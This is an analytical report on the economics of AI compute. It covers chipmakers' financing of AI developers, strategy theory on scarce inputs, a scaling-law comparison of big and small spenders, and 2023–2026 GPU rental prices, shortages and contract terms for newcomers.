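Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, but no outside money has come in. In effect, it has traded the chips for shares with a stated value of $10 billion. If the developer fails, the chipmaker has lost the cost of the chips and whatever another customer would have paid for them. Altman's offer of OpenAI tokens to startups in return for equity works in much the same way.

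Such deals aren't necessarily improper. *The AI race may be decided by financing* (Brady, 2026) notes that General Motors and General Electric long helped customers pay for their products. Huang defends the deals by saying that AI laboratories are the first startups to need tens of billions of dollars to get started. But the deals make sales figures harder to interpret. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*, the analyst Gil Luria says that a sale to CoreWeave with Nvidia's money is "not as good as" a sale to Microsoft backed by a chain of paying customers.

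In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. Equal payments would have come to $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, so OpenAI would have needed to raise at least four fifths of the cost from other sources.

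The companies never completed the deal. In December, Nvidia's finance chief said they still had no definitive agreement. In February 2026, Huang told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Later that month, eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported that Nvidia would instead buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares. Huang said in March that investing the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026)). The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* adds that some people inside Nvidia had expressed doubts.

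In August 2026 Nvidia then agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy will build and lease to OpenAI for 20 years. Lenders wanted a stronger company behind the project because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover parts of the lease and power payments and some of the loss in the site's value. Press reports in July had put the figure at $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026).

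Most of that reduction came from covering less of the campus. The guarantee applies to 4.25 of the planned 8 gigawatts, with an option on the rest, according to Nvidia (2026). If the July figure was for all 8 gigawatts, the guarantee per gigawatt fell only from about $31 billion to $25 billion.

In return, the site will use only Nvidia's chips. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia says it expects each generation of hardware installed there to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. It denies that this is circular financing, because OpenAI will pay the lease. Unlike the 2025 plan, a guarantee doesn't give the customer cash to spend on chips. But it still helps OpenAI obtain a site that it could not finance alone, and Nvidia gains a place to install its products. If OpenAI left, Nvidia could look for another tenant but, as with Amodei's spare capacity, finding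 one would be much harder if demand for AI was weak everywhere.

AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, has done the reverse and offered its customers a stake in itself. OpenAI and Meta can earn the right to buy up to 320 million AMD shares at a penny each. OpenAI's shares could amount to 10% of the company, according to *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025), and AMD's share price rose 24% on the day of the announcement. OpenAI therefore stands to profit when investors expect more demand for chips, which gives its executives another reason to predict that demand.

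### Does position predict opinion?

| Position | Speakers | Claim | What the speaker stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) | Compute is revenue, or the "currency of intelligence" | Orders, and lenders willing to finance them |
| Cloud owner | Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet) | Power, land and supplies limit growth | An explanation for unmet demand and high spending |
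| Developer raising money | Altman, Brockman, Sarah Friar (OpenAI) | Compute brings revenue and helps decide who wins | Capital for data centres |
| Developer short of compute | Amodei, Krishna Rao (Anthropic) | Compute is vital, but buying too much is dangerous | A reputation for prudence despite smaller purchases |
| Small developer | Sutskever (SSI), Frosst (Cohere) | Ideas matter more than scale; much capacity never appears | Investors who believe a small company can compete |

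The categories overlap, since OpenAI also says it is short of compute and Anthropic also raises money, but a speaker's business position still predicts their opinion quite well. Neither chip seller says ideas matter more than scale, and neither small developer says the lab with the most compute will win.

Executives' views on compute would match their companies' interests if they said whatever suited those companies, but also if they were sincere. Someone who believes that compute decides everything will try to raise a trillion dollars for data centres, and someone who believes that ideas are the bottleneck may leave to start a small laboratory, as Sutskever did. The match is a reason to trust these confident statements less, but it can't show which of them are false.

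Remarks that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. Nadella admitted that Microsoft had bought chips it couldn't use, which must have been unwelcome news to shareholders. He had a motive to explain why Microsoft was turning work away, but blaming a shortage of Nvidia's chips would have been less embarrassing. Sutskever conceded that compute sets companies apart when they work within the same paradigm, which is awkward for him because his laboratory has only $3 billion. He argued that much of his rivals' money goes to inference and products. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

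In a concession of his own, Altman told Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts Conversations with Tyler, that he was sure people could build "incredibly smart models with much less compute". He also worried about the whole industry "chasing a dead-end paradigm", for example if computing with light replaced today's chips. He still expects people to want more compute as it gets cheaper. But if he is right that smart models can be built with much less compute, a large stock of chips will do more to protect OpenAI's sales than to protect its technical lead.

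Spending is better evidence of what executives believe than their statements are, though it matters whose money they spend. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed itself to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, more than 100 times its reported annual revenue of $13 billion. Brockman told Goldman that ten times the compute might not bring quite ten times the revenue, but that it would come close. OpenAI has staked its future on that belief. But much of the money has to come from investors, lenders and suppliers, who would share the losses, and the size of a commitment can change, as Nvidia's did. Anthropic also took a real risk by holding back on spending, because it could have lost customers it couldn't serve.

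Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee is large even for Nvidia, and is good evidence that the company expects someone to want the Ohio site for many years. It is much weaker evidence that compute will put OpenAI ahead, because Nvidia also owns shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which owns xAI, and can sell chips to whichever laboratory wins.

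## Economic theory: when a scarce input gives an advantage

Economists who study business strategy have a general account of when a scarce resource makes one firm more profitable than its rivals. It starts from the fact that developers have to pay for compute, which executives tend to overlook when they make claims about it.

### Why the price matters

Barney (1986), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, argues that if all bidders can foresee what a resource will be worth, they will bid its price up to about that amount. The winning bidder might then dominate its industry and still earn only a normal return, because the rest of the gain went to the seller. A buyer does better only when firms disagree about the resource's future value and that buyer turns out to be right.

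In an invented example, Developer A rents a gigawatt of capacity for five years at $10 billion a year. A year later, rents have risen, and Developer B has to pay $16 billion a year for the same capacity. The two have equally good models and staff, and each gigawatt earns $18 billion a year after all costs except rent. A therefore makes $8 billion a year and B makes $2 billion. Over the four years left on its contract, A makes $24 billion more than B and can spend the difference on researchers, price cuts or more chips.

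Only $2 billion of A's $8 billion annual profit comes from its AI business, the same amount as B's, because A could sublet its gigawatt for $16 billion. The other $6 billion is a gain from trading in compute, which a property company that had signed the same lease would also have made. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, warn that a firm overstates the returns on its products if it ignores what its scarce assets would fetch elsewhere. If a gigawatt used for AI earned only $15 billion, A would report a $5 billion profit from selling AI, even though it could make $6 billion by closing the business and subletting.

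A may also just have been lucky. If a 60% rise in rents and a 60% fall were equally likely when it signed, A had an even chance of paying $6 billion a year too much. Barney argues that a firm can make better forecasts than its rivals by studying its own skills, but not by studying the market, since they can all do that. For instance, a developer that has tested an unreleased model may know better than any chipmaker how much capacity its customers will soon want. Even so, Amodei was very unsure in late 2025 how much revenue Anthropic would earn the next year.

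A company with privileged access can also get a resource for less than it is worth. Barney treats cheaper capital as a special case of differing expectations. That fits AI developers fairly well, since Nvidia was willing to guarantee part of OpenAI's Ohio lease when lenders were wary of it. Rationing can also give some buyers a bargain. If a chipmaker keeps its price below what buyers would pay and chooses whom to supply, rivals cannot get the favoured customers' chips by offering more.

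### Which parts of compute rivals can copy

Five years later, Barney's *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* set out four tests for a resource that might keep a firm ahead. The resource should be valuable, rare, hard to copy and hard to replace with something else.

Compute is valuable, since no one can train or sell a model without it. Whether it is rare depends on the amount. A startup can rent a few hundred chips, but only a handful of companies can get a gigawatt of compute. Those companies are the ones competing to build the best model, so having a gigawatt gives none of them much advantage over the others.

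The hardest question is whether rivals can copy the resource. In a reply to Barney, Dierickx and Cool pointed out that firms cannot buy some of their most important resources. A firm has to build its customers' trust or its ability to do research over years. By contrast, they argue, an asset that anyone can freely trade gives no lasting advantage, because a rival can buy it too. Chips are that kind of asset. For example, Anthropic could rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 site and use it for its own models.

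Some of what a developer needs besides chips is harder to copy because it takes time to build. Dierickx and Cool give the example of an English lord's lawn, which takes good soil, good seed and five centuries of regular mowing. They argue that doubling the spending doesn't halve the time. The same is true of a grid connection, an order for gas turbines or a team that has learned to keep 100,000 chips running together. But the delay for a data centre is only a few years, so this kind of head start protects a developer for no longer than that unless it keeps creating new ones.

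Chips also lose their commercial value quickly. Dierickx and Cool argue that a stock that decays quickly does little to deter competitors, because the leader has to keep rebuilding it. If a chip's useful life is about 36 months, the figure given in the newsletter defaultstate, a developer with twice its rival's compute must replace nearly all of it within about three years, and the rival can bid for the same chips. The leader can still stay ahead if its lead makes replacement easier. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this might happen: compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance the next generation of data centres. But customers can switch, which weakens this effect, and so does outside funding. OpenAI and Anthropic both paid for compute with investors' money long before their revenue could cover it.

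Peteraf (1993), in *The Cornerstones of Competitive Advantage*, adds that to give a lasting advantage, a resource must be worth more inside the firm than outside it. Her example of an unlikely source is a brilliant scientist who would be just as productive anywhere. Google's chip design team may meet this condition better than its chips do, because the team's work depends on Google's software, data centres and long experience with earlier designs.

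Peteraf also explains why high profits during a shortage are poor evidence of an advantage. When supply can't grow quickly, the price must cover the costs of the most expensive producer whose output customers still need, so producers with lower costs make extra money. If five developers had signed leases at $10 billion before rents rose to $16 billion, all five would profit from the shortage, but none would have gained an advantage over the other four. Their extra profits would shrink as new capacity opened.

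The last test is whether something else can replace the scarce input. Dierickx and Cool describe how Canon designed copiers that needed little servicing, which made Xerox's large service network much less valuable. A better training method could do the same to a stock of chips by letting a small developer match a large one's model. But unlike Canon's design, which did nothing for Xerox's network, a better training method also makes the large developer's chips more productive.

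### Buying capacity to keep it from rivals

A developer may want compute partly to keep it from competitors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a leading developer earns $30 billion a year while it has a market to itself. If a rival gets a gigawatt, competition lowers prices, the leader's profit falls to $18 billion, and the rival earns $8 billion before paying for the capacity. The rival will therefore bid up to $8 billion for the gigawatt, while the leader will bid up to $12 billion to protect its profit, even if it never uses the chips.

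This works only if the leader can buy everything the rival might use. With three separate gigawatts on the market, it would have to pay at least $8 billion for each, or $24 billion in all, to protect $12 billion of profit. If there are several established developers, the one that keeps a newcomer out pays the whole cost, even though the others also benefit.

In *Competition for Scarce Resources*, Eső, Nocke and White (2007) model identical firms that first bid for a fixed total amount of capacity and then compete for the same customers. Each firm's costs rise as it produces more. When total capacity is small, the firms buy equal shares and use all of it. When it is large, one firm buys far more than it needs and leaves some idle, while the others stay small and use all of theirs.

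Firms have more reason to hoard capacity when it is plentiful than when it is scarce. In a shortage, output is already low and prices are high, so leaving capacity idle would waste valuable production. When capacity is plentiful, using all of it would push prices down, so a firm can profit by keeping some of it off the market. The paper gives the example of British petrol companies that bought up filling stations and poured concrete into the underground tanks. In the paper's model, adding capacity can reduce total output if the addition is just enough to make hoarding worthwhile.

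For AI, this suggests that hoarding is a greater danger after a shortage than during one. The model supports few other conclusions about AI, since developers are far from identical and buy compute through many private contracts, although Eső and colleagues find that bargaining among firms can divide the input the same way an auction would. xAI rented out Colossus 1 during a shortage, which is at least consistent with the model because the capacity went to a company that could use it.

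In *Competitive foreclosure*, Burguet and Sákovics (2017) study a market closer to the one for compute, in which suppliers have limited capacity and there is no central auction. They find that firms trying to shut out competitors pay more for the input and buy more of it in total. Suppliers such as Nvidia would gain from such a contest whichever developer won. Outsiders would find the contest hard to recognise, because developers that expected strong demand would drive up prices and orders in much the same way.

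Companies that already own chips have a cheaper way to discourage competitors. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, suggests that they could set prices above their running costs but too low for a newcomer to recover the cost of new hardware. This strategy works only if they bought the chips at the right time. According to the same analysis, the most exposed developer is one that, unlike the luckier Developer A, financed a huge build-out when memory prices were at their peak.

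### The "meek models" calculation

Even a developer that keeps increasing its lead in compute may get less and less from it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that spends more on training every year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. They use a scaling law for a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

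Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 stays the same however much compute is used. The rest of the loss, called the reducible loss, falls by about 30% each time compute grows tenfold.

The paper assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year ($g_h$) and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective ($g_{alg}$). Both developers get these improvements, so the effective compute of the meek developer grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8, or about 3.9, every year. The big spender also raises its budget 3.57-fold a year ($g_i$), which brings its growth to a factor of 14. If both start with compute $C_0$, and $A$ and $\alpha$ stand for 1070 and 0.155, the difference in their losses after $t$ years is:

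$$\Delta L(t) = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left[(g_h g_{alg})^{-\alpha t} - (g_h g_{alg} g_i)^{-\alpha t}\right]$$

At first the difference grows, because the big spender improves faster. Later it shrinks, because the big spender has little reducible loss left to remove while the meek developer is still catching up. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak. If $m$ is the yearly growth factor of the meek developer's effective compute (3.9) and $b$ is the big spender's (14), then:

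$$t^* = \frac{\ln(\ln b) - \ln(\ln m)}{\alpha\,(\ln b - \ln m)} = \frac{\ln 2.639 - \ln 1.366}{0.155 \times 1.273} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

With the paper's starting point of $10^{20}$ FLOP for $1,000, the formulas give these values:

| Years | Big spender's budget | Its loss | Meek developer's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.26 | 2.39 | 0.12 |
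| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 1.92 | 2.12 | 0.20 |
| 5 | about $580,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

After ten years, the big spender is paying about 340,000 times as much for less than half of its peak lead.

The timing of the peak is sensitive to the scaling law. An older law from 2020 has an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, so both developers approach the limit more slowly. The peak then comes at about 9.1 years by the same equation, though the paper gives about 10. The starting budget $C_0$ doesn't appear in that equation, so the timing would be the same for a developer whose budget stays at $1 billion.

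The 3.3 years start when the meek developer's budget was enough for a leading model, which the paper puts at 2017 for a budget of $1,000. The forecast therefore applies to a developer that stops raising its budget, which the main AI companies have not done. If a rival always spends half as much as the leader, the formula gives the rival about 11% more reducible loss at every point, and the absolute difference shrinks from the start.

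The result also depends on measuring the lead as a difference in loss. That difference peaks and then shrinks, but the ratio between the two developers' reducible losses keeps growing. The meek developer's reducible loss is about twice the big spender's at the peak and seven times as large after ten years. Which measure matters depends on what customers pay for. A difference of 0.09 may be imperceptible to customers who want fluent text, but the ratio may be the better guide for those who want an agent to finish a long task that any single mistake would ruin.

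Gundlach and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that little text involves elementary arithmetic, but a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text, so a tiny improvement in average loss can hide a large gain in ability. They also calculate that the big spender's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap narrowed between the best model overall and the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. That benefits people who use cheap models, but it is weak evidence on whether small developers can keep up, because a company with enormous compute can make a cheap model too. A comparison based on model size addresses that question more directly. There the gap seemed to be constant or growing, though the paper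 calls the result inconclusive.

The paper's scaling law describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. The paper leaves open whether the result holds for reinforcement learning or for training on data that models generate themselves. Both can teach a model things that human text doesn't contain, so the limit of 1.7 may not apply. This is a serious caveat because reinforcement learning is now one of the two main stages of training.

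Contests are the other exception, because a small difference in ability can decide who wins when two models compete directly, as in a game. A developer with ever more compute might then keep extending its lead, at least until both sides approached perfect play. A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), distinguishes measures of performance on which outspending brings only a temporary lead from those with no upper limit. It concludes that the owners of compute can entrench their position where unlimited improvement is valuable. The commercial case for ever-larger budgets therefore depends on which kind of performance customers will pay for.

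### Wider access and new abilities

Cheaper training helps small developers catch up with today's best models, but it also lets large developers build better ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people could therefore afford that level of accuracy, while anyone who could still spend $1,000 could train a better model.

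In their model, performance depends on the money invested, $i$, through the amount of compute it buys and the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Better hardware raises $f_h$ and better algorithms raise $f_a$. If everyone gets the same improvements, the developer with the largest $i$ always has the highest performance. When a new ability requires a certain level of performance, that developer reaches that level first, a medium-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual does too.

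At the growth rates in the "meek models" paper, effective compute per dollar rises 3.9-fold a year. A developer with half the leader's budget would then match the leader's present model after about six months, and one with a tenth of the budget after about 20 months, though the leader would have a newer model by then.

The two papers are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, the large developer stays ahead and the small one keeps improving. They differ over how much the remaining lead is worth. If ability rises smoothly with performance, a shrinking difference in loss will matter less and less. Pilz and colleagues stress thresholds, such as the point at which text becomes coherent enough for a chatbot. A leader that crosses a threshold first may have the new market to itself for some time, even if its model is only slightly better on average.

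A series of such head starts could be worth a lot, provided new thresholds keep appearing. Some tasks eventually leave little room for improvement. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one has almost no commercial value, and small developers can catch up completely. But in trading or litigation, being slightly better than an opponent may always be worth paying for.

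A leader can also use a temporary lead to gain a more lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which might keep customers from leaving even after a rival's model caught up. In Dierickx and Cool's terms, Google would be using an asset that rivals can buy to gain one that they would have to build themselves.

All of this assumes that every developer gets the same efficiency improvements. Some improvements that seem to favour small developers spread to large ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) discusses methods for training a model on scattered chips with little communication between them, and predicts that the hyperscalers will adopt any that prove better than their own. Improvements spread less easily from large developers to small ones. OpenAI published details of the design, data and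 algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

Secrecy changes the size of the lead more than its timing. If the meek developer's algorithms improved only 1.67-fold a year (the square root of the paper's 2.8) while the big spender's still improved at the full rate, the difference in loss would peak after about 4.1 years instead of 3.3 and would be about two thirds larger. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that unpublished methods spread mainly when employees changed companies, so a developer that can't retain its researchers may be unable to keep secret much of what its compute helped it discover.

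## Prices and contracts: how scarce compute is and who is shut out

The rental market for AI chips gives fairly good evidence of how scarce compute has been, and it shows that compute has been scarcer for some buyers than for others. This difference matters for competition because, in theory, a shortage that affected every developer equally would raise all their costs without putting any of them ahead.

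### H100 rents since 2023

Rental prices are easiest to follow for Nvidia's H100 because companies have rented it throughout the AI boom. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history in dollars per chip per hour. The composite index combines prices from many cloud providers with surveys of what customers pay under contract. The contract prices below cover the middle half of one-year deals.

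| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| July 2025 | $1.70–2.00 | $1.85 | $2.79 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
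| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | – |

One-year rents fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025. By then cloud companies had plenty of chips and were competing to rent them out, and most people expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, arrived. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, demand for open-weight models and coding agents then used up most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026. The Hindustan Times story, citing SemiAnalysis data, reports that one-year H100 rents in October 2026 were 60% higher than a year earlier. That works out at about $2.70 an hour.

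SemiAnalysis also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, so it is close to the market it measures. Other sources report smaller increases in H100 rents. When SemiAnalysis put the rise at 40%, people in the Chinese market told a local outlet that it was 20% to 30% (TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*). The price tracker Ornn found that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, while rents for the newer H200 and B200 more than doubled (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*).

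The composite index hardly moved between October 2025 and March 2026, even though contract prices rose 38%. Providers set a fixed price for on-demand rental (by the hour, without a contract) and seldom change it, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price goes up. On-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in January and had sold out by February, but the index still did not reflect the shortage in March.

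Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate short-term use, have the opposite problem because they swing so much. An hour on a B200 cost $6.11 on 30 May 2026 and $4.22 three weeks later, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). The article attributes much of the fall to customers who had overspent on AI. Uber, for example, used up its 2026 AI budget by April and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. This is some evidence against SemiAnalysis's view that AI tools are worth so much more than they cost that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back.

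### Why an ageing chip gained value

A chip normally loses value as it ages, because newer ones do the same work for less. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for $4.50 an hour. A customer who can get either will pay no more than $1.50 an hour for the old one. If new chips sell out and customers would pay $9 an hour for one, the old chip is worth up to $3 an hour. Rising rents for old chips are therefore a sign that customers can't get enough new ones.

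In one quarter of 2026, most of the Oracle chips whose contracts came up for renewal were at least four years old, and Oracle rented them out again for 20% more, according to Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026). Microsoft, however, was giving up capacity it rented from Oracle because the chips were too old for its needs.

Elon Musk has claimed that H100s now rent for more than when they were new (Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*). He had a motive to say so, since his company SpaceX earns billions of dollars renting out chips. SemiAnalysis's figures don't support the claim for one-year contracts, which cost about $3.05 an hour in early 2023 and $2.70 in October 2026. But a customer who signed in late 2024 at $2.00 would pay more on renewal.

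Part of the increase reflects higher costs. Memory prices rose about sixfold in a year, according to SemiAnalysis, and in January 2026 server makers raised their prices by more than their extra memory costs. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres because they expected lower returns. The list price of one Nvidia workstation chip rose from $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 in August 2026 (The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*). Higher replacement costs also raise the value of the chips companies already own.

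Rents also seem to have risen well above cost, at least for large clusters that are ready to use. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, told investors that the company's new deployments pay for themselves in less than a year. Dylan Patel's estimates of $50 billion to build a gigawatt and $10 billion a year to rent it imply a payback period of five years, before running costs. SpaceX prefers short contracts at close to spot prices, so it gains more from a shortage than a provider with five-year contracts, and would lose more in a glut.

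Very old chips have also stayed in use because many of the halls that house them can't run newer ones without being rebuilt. CoreWeave has signed a contract into 2029 for A100s, a chip from 2020. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, many of the halls that house A100s can supply and cool only about 20 kilowatts per rack, while a Blackwell rack needs 120 to 140. For the owner of such a hall, almost any rent is better than none. This explains why A100s are still available, but customers would not commit to renting them into 2029 if they expected better chips to be plentiful.

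The contract also casts doubt on the newsletter defaultstate's figure of about 36 months for a chip's useful life. If old chips keep earning for six or nine years, a developer that already owns a large stock does not have to replace it as quickly, and its head start lasts longer.

### What holds back supply

Rents rose even though the industry was adding capacity very quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. When customers buy more of something at a higher price, demand must have grown faster than supply. The shortage of 2026 therefore came more from very strong demand than from a failure to produce chips.

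Memory is still one of the tightest inputs. The main makers of high-bandwidth memory had already promised their whole output for 2026 (Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026)), and the research firm TrendForce expects memory in general to stay scarce through 2027. In April, SemiAnalysis also listed TSMC's advanced wafers as a limit. At a conference that month, Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia added power, grid connections and other components, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Neither SemiAnalysis nor Galabov singled out advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

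Companies may wait months for a building and electricity before they can use the chips they have bought. CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power in August 2026 but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation. In October, Amazon bought about €4.3 billion worth of Nvidia racks that it could not yet power, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX cerca GPU NVIDIA GB300 per Grok*. If that is right, chip sales in late 2026 overstate the compute that customers could use.

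Grid connections can take even longer. Microsoft withdrew from a data centre that the neocloud Nscale was planning in Essex, England, after the site's grid connection was delayed into the 2030s (Mehraj, in *Microsoft tightens oversight of neocloud data center projects, Bloomberg News reports*). Politics has also become an obstacle. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governor's election in November 2026, has said she would ban new data centre projects until the state legislature passes rules for the industry.

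Inexperienced builders cause further delays. United Daily News' *微軟砸數百億美元捧紅新雲端* (2026), a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's reporting, says a Texas site that the neocloud IREN is building for Microsoft had a generator fire in April, late hardware in August and then problems with its fibre-optic cabling. IREN says Microsoft requested the latest change. Microsoft's finance chief has complained on three earnings calls about suppliers that deliver capacity late.

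### Falling rents and resold capacity

Some chip rents began to fall in late 2026. On 4 December, SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for two of Nvidia's newest Blackwell products, the B300 and GB300, had eased by 10% in November. This was the first monthly fall for many contracts (IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*). An executive at an AI company told The Information that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had already agreed to rent.

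A new American export rule explains part of the fall in chip rents. Data centres across Asia had planned to rent Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, and when the US government moved to stop this, they offered the capacity to American customers instead. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in mid-November, which was still 58% more than a year before. Traders seem to expect the restrictions to last, even though Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, and he is a prominent supporter of selling chips to China. Chinese companies presumably wanted the chips as much as ever, so this part of the fall is weak evidence about total demand for compute.

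Musk offered another explanation, that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising for large, well-connected ones. His own company's prices fit this only partly. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rates for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. But SpaceX was also seeking a new customer for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly did not want to keep, and was asking around $5 an hour when Ornn's price was $6.53. That block is ten times Musk's threshold, though the chips are an older generation.

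Earlier forecasts of a glut have a mixed record. In March 2025, analysts at TD Cowen noticed that Microsoft had dropped about 2 gigawatts of projects and concluded that data centres were oversupplied (Bank Automation News' *Microsoft abandons data center projects, TD Cowen says*). H100 rents did fall for another seven months, but Google and Meta took over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up. That October, the software company Cast AI predicted a sharp drop in prices (Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*), but one-year H100 rents were then at their lowest point and about to rise. One weak month in late 2026 is therefore not enough to show that the shortage is over.

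Cancelled projects are also ambiguous. They suggest a surplus when nobody wants the capacity, but they worsen the shortage when the cause is a lack of electricity. Microsoft pulled out of the Essex project because of the late power connection. The robotics company Figure AI took some of the Texas capacity that Microsoft turned down, and Anthropic and Google have been buying more from neoclouds while Microsoft hesitates.

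### How hoarding exaggerates demand

Some AI companies sign contracts for extra computing capacity in case they can't get it later, according to Hindustan Times. SemiAnalysis found that customers who had on-demand chips in early 2026 would not give them up, even after providers raised prices. Microsoft tries to discourage hoarding with a "use it or lose it" policy, under which customers can lose access to servers that sit idle for a few hours, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026).

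The same article cites a Cast AI report that 95% of the GPU capacity set aside by thousands of organisations was idle. Cast AI sells software to reduce such waste, and its customers probably differ from AI laboratories, which have specialists to keep their chips busy. Even so, if those organisations raised their use from 5% to 10%, they could do twice as much work with the same chips.

Strategic hoarding, or buying capacity to keep it from rivals, should be more common when capacity is plentiful. In 2026, companies seem to be hoarding more as insurance against shortages. This still makes the shortage worse, because other companies can't use what one holds in reserve. It also makes demand less reliable, since customers who ordered extra out of fear may all try to sell it at once when the fear passes. The sellers at the November trading event may have been an early sign of this.

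### The terms that newcomers face

Cloud companies used to rent small clusters of chips to almost anyone, without a long commitment. By autumn 2026, according to Hindustan Times, they required contracts of several years, with upfront payments often as high as 30%. Some startups also need a guarantor who will pay if they can't. Microsoft gives priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spend most on its cloud, and customers who want Blackwell chips have to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year. At $4 an hour per chip, that would cost $35 million, with $10.5 million due upfront at the 30% rate.

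Such terms can exclude a company that could afford the compute it needs. In 2025, a startup backed by Y Combinator wanted 120 chips for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $2.70 per chip per hour, two months would cost about $470,000. A one-year contract would cost $2.8 million and a three-year one $8.5 million, and the chips would sit idle for most of that time unless the startup could sublet them.

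Y Combinator opened a cluster for its own startups in July 2026. Other investors reserve chips and rent them to the companies they back, or guarantee those companies' contracts. Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm, has a small team that tracks available chips and has negotiated deals worth billions of dollars over five years. It sometimes asks suppliers about capacity before it has decided to invest. Startups without such backers are in a weaker position, so a compute shortage also gives certain investors an advantage.

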